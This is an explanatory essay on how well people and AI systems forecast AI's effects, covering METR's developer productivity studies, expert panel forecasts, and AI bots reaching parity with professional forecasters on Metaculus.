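Forecasting AI's effects on society would be easier if people could judge its effect on their own work. METR tested whether 16 experienced programmers could do this between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A virtual coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on that task.

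The table shows the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

Even after finishing the work, the developers thought AI had saved them time. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they spent time waiting for, reading and correcting code they did not use. The result applies to the particular people, projects and tools studied, and the tools were far weaker than those of 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

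Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, it estimates 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

The true time saving was probably larger than measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they kept some tasks out of the experiment. One left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

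Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and 10% less time with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the experiment, the measured saving is 10%.

METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR has concluded that its second experiment is only weak evidence of how much faster AI makes people, and is changing the design. Once a practice becomes normal, researchers have more trouble finding people willing to go without it, which makes forecasts of its effects harder to score.

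Self-reports are still a poor substitute for measurement. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At that time, METR was running a study that found AI slowed experienced developers down. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of speed, so both results could be right. But seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

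### What the expert panel has got right so far

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, known as LEAP, which had 339 experts in its first report. Each month the panellists make numerical forecasts of AI's abilities, use and effects.

Most of the early results concern AI's abilities, which experts have tended to underestimate. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the panel predicted that, by the end of the year, the longest software tasks a model could complete 80% of the time would be ones that take a person 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In an earlier survey, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters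 Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute), the median expert expected the best score on a coding test to be 14% in 2026, but a model has already scored 33%.

Other forecasters have overestimated AI progress. Progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Capability forecasts have thus been both too low and too high, but people usually learn the size of the error within a year or two.

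Fewer forecasts of behaviour have been scored. The panel's median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*. A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the share at 5.7% in August 2025. If the institute uses that figure to score the forecast, the experts underestimated how much people were already using AI. The 2025 forecast was closer to an estimate of current use than a prediction, so its error provides little evidence about the accuracy of the 2030 forecast.

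The experts also predicted that 15% of adults would use AI for companionship or emotional support every day by 2030, but it is too early to score that forecast. In the 2026 survey, 68% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over 20 years, which will be hard to score even after those 20 years.

Use of AI can fall short of forecasts. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, had predicted that a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales from purchases completed by AI agents, and that advertisers would spend $5 billion on reaching those agents. It graded this a miss. Of its ten predictions from 2025, two were right, five partly right and three wrong.

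### Machines that forecast

Forecasting is cognitive labour, so it is getting cheaper too. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, runs a seasonal contest called the Metaculus Cup. Earlier in 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time any AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). A contest has only about fifty questions, so luck greatly affects who comes first.

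A separate Metaculus series gives better evidence because it compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The table combines earlier results from Metaculus with those in Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026).

| Period | Professionals' lead over the bots, in points |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | 8.9 |
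| January to March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | 20.0 |
| May to August 2026 | 0.26 |

A lead of 0.26 points is a statistical tie. For most of the period before 2026, the bots showed no clear sign of catching up, so a forecaster who extended that trend would not have predicted the tie.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from its own test, though it last collected forecasts from people in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do now. *The copier line* raises a more serious problem. Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and forecasters can see the market's price. Of 527 entrants, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none demonstrably beat it. Questions about practices that hardly anyone has adopted usually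 have no market price to copy.

Forecasts no better than a professional's would still be valuable if they cost much less. For example, a forecaster could ask whether each of 300 English councils will require proof of identity from people who object to new buildings, once assuming that objections double there and once assuming that they don't. Asking about five possible reactions instead of one would make 3,000 conditional forecasts. If five people each spent half an hour on every forecast at $100 an hour, the set would cost $750,000. At $1 per forecast, machines could make them all for $3,000 and repeat the exercise every month.

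The forecaster could then see which kinds of council seem likely to react and which assumptions matter most. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets probabilities from AI systems beside those of experts. It also publishes the systems' written reasons, so readers can look for bad assumptions. This is another advantage of machines, since few people would write out reasons for 3,000 answers.

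Someone still has to find out what happened before the forecasts can be scored. In each council, objections either double or they don't, so half of the 3,000 forecasts can be scored. If each outcome takes ten minutes to look up at $60 an hour, scoring them costs $15,000, five times as much as making all the forecasts. The scores would also be less informative than 1,500 independent tests, because if the machine is wrong about how councils see identity checks, it will probably make the same mistake 300 times.

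None of the tests so far shows whether machines can forecast slow social effects. The 297 questions in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) all concerned events due to be settled between January and May. A forecaster can do well on such questions by following the news and knowing how often similar events happen. To predict how courts or employers will have changed in five years, a forecaster also has to work out how people will respond to one another.

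Researchers could ask models to forecast past events, but the outcomes may be in the models' training data. Withholding text written after a certain date would help, but older models trained before the events are also much weaker than new ones. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts of AI's effect on jobs over the next decade, most of which will take years to score.

Bots first tied with the professionals in 2026, so the first five-year forecasts from bots this good can be scored in 2031. Some evidence about people should arrive slightly earlier, from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with questions about 2030. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the answers will help show whether people who are good at short-range forecasts are also good at longer ones.
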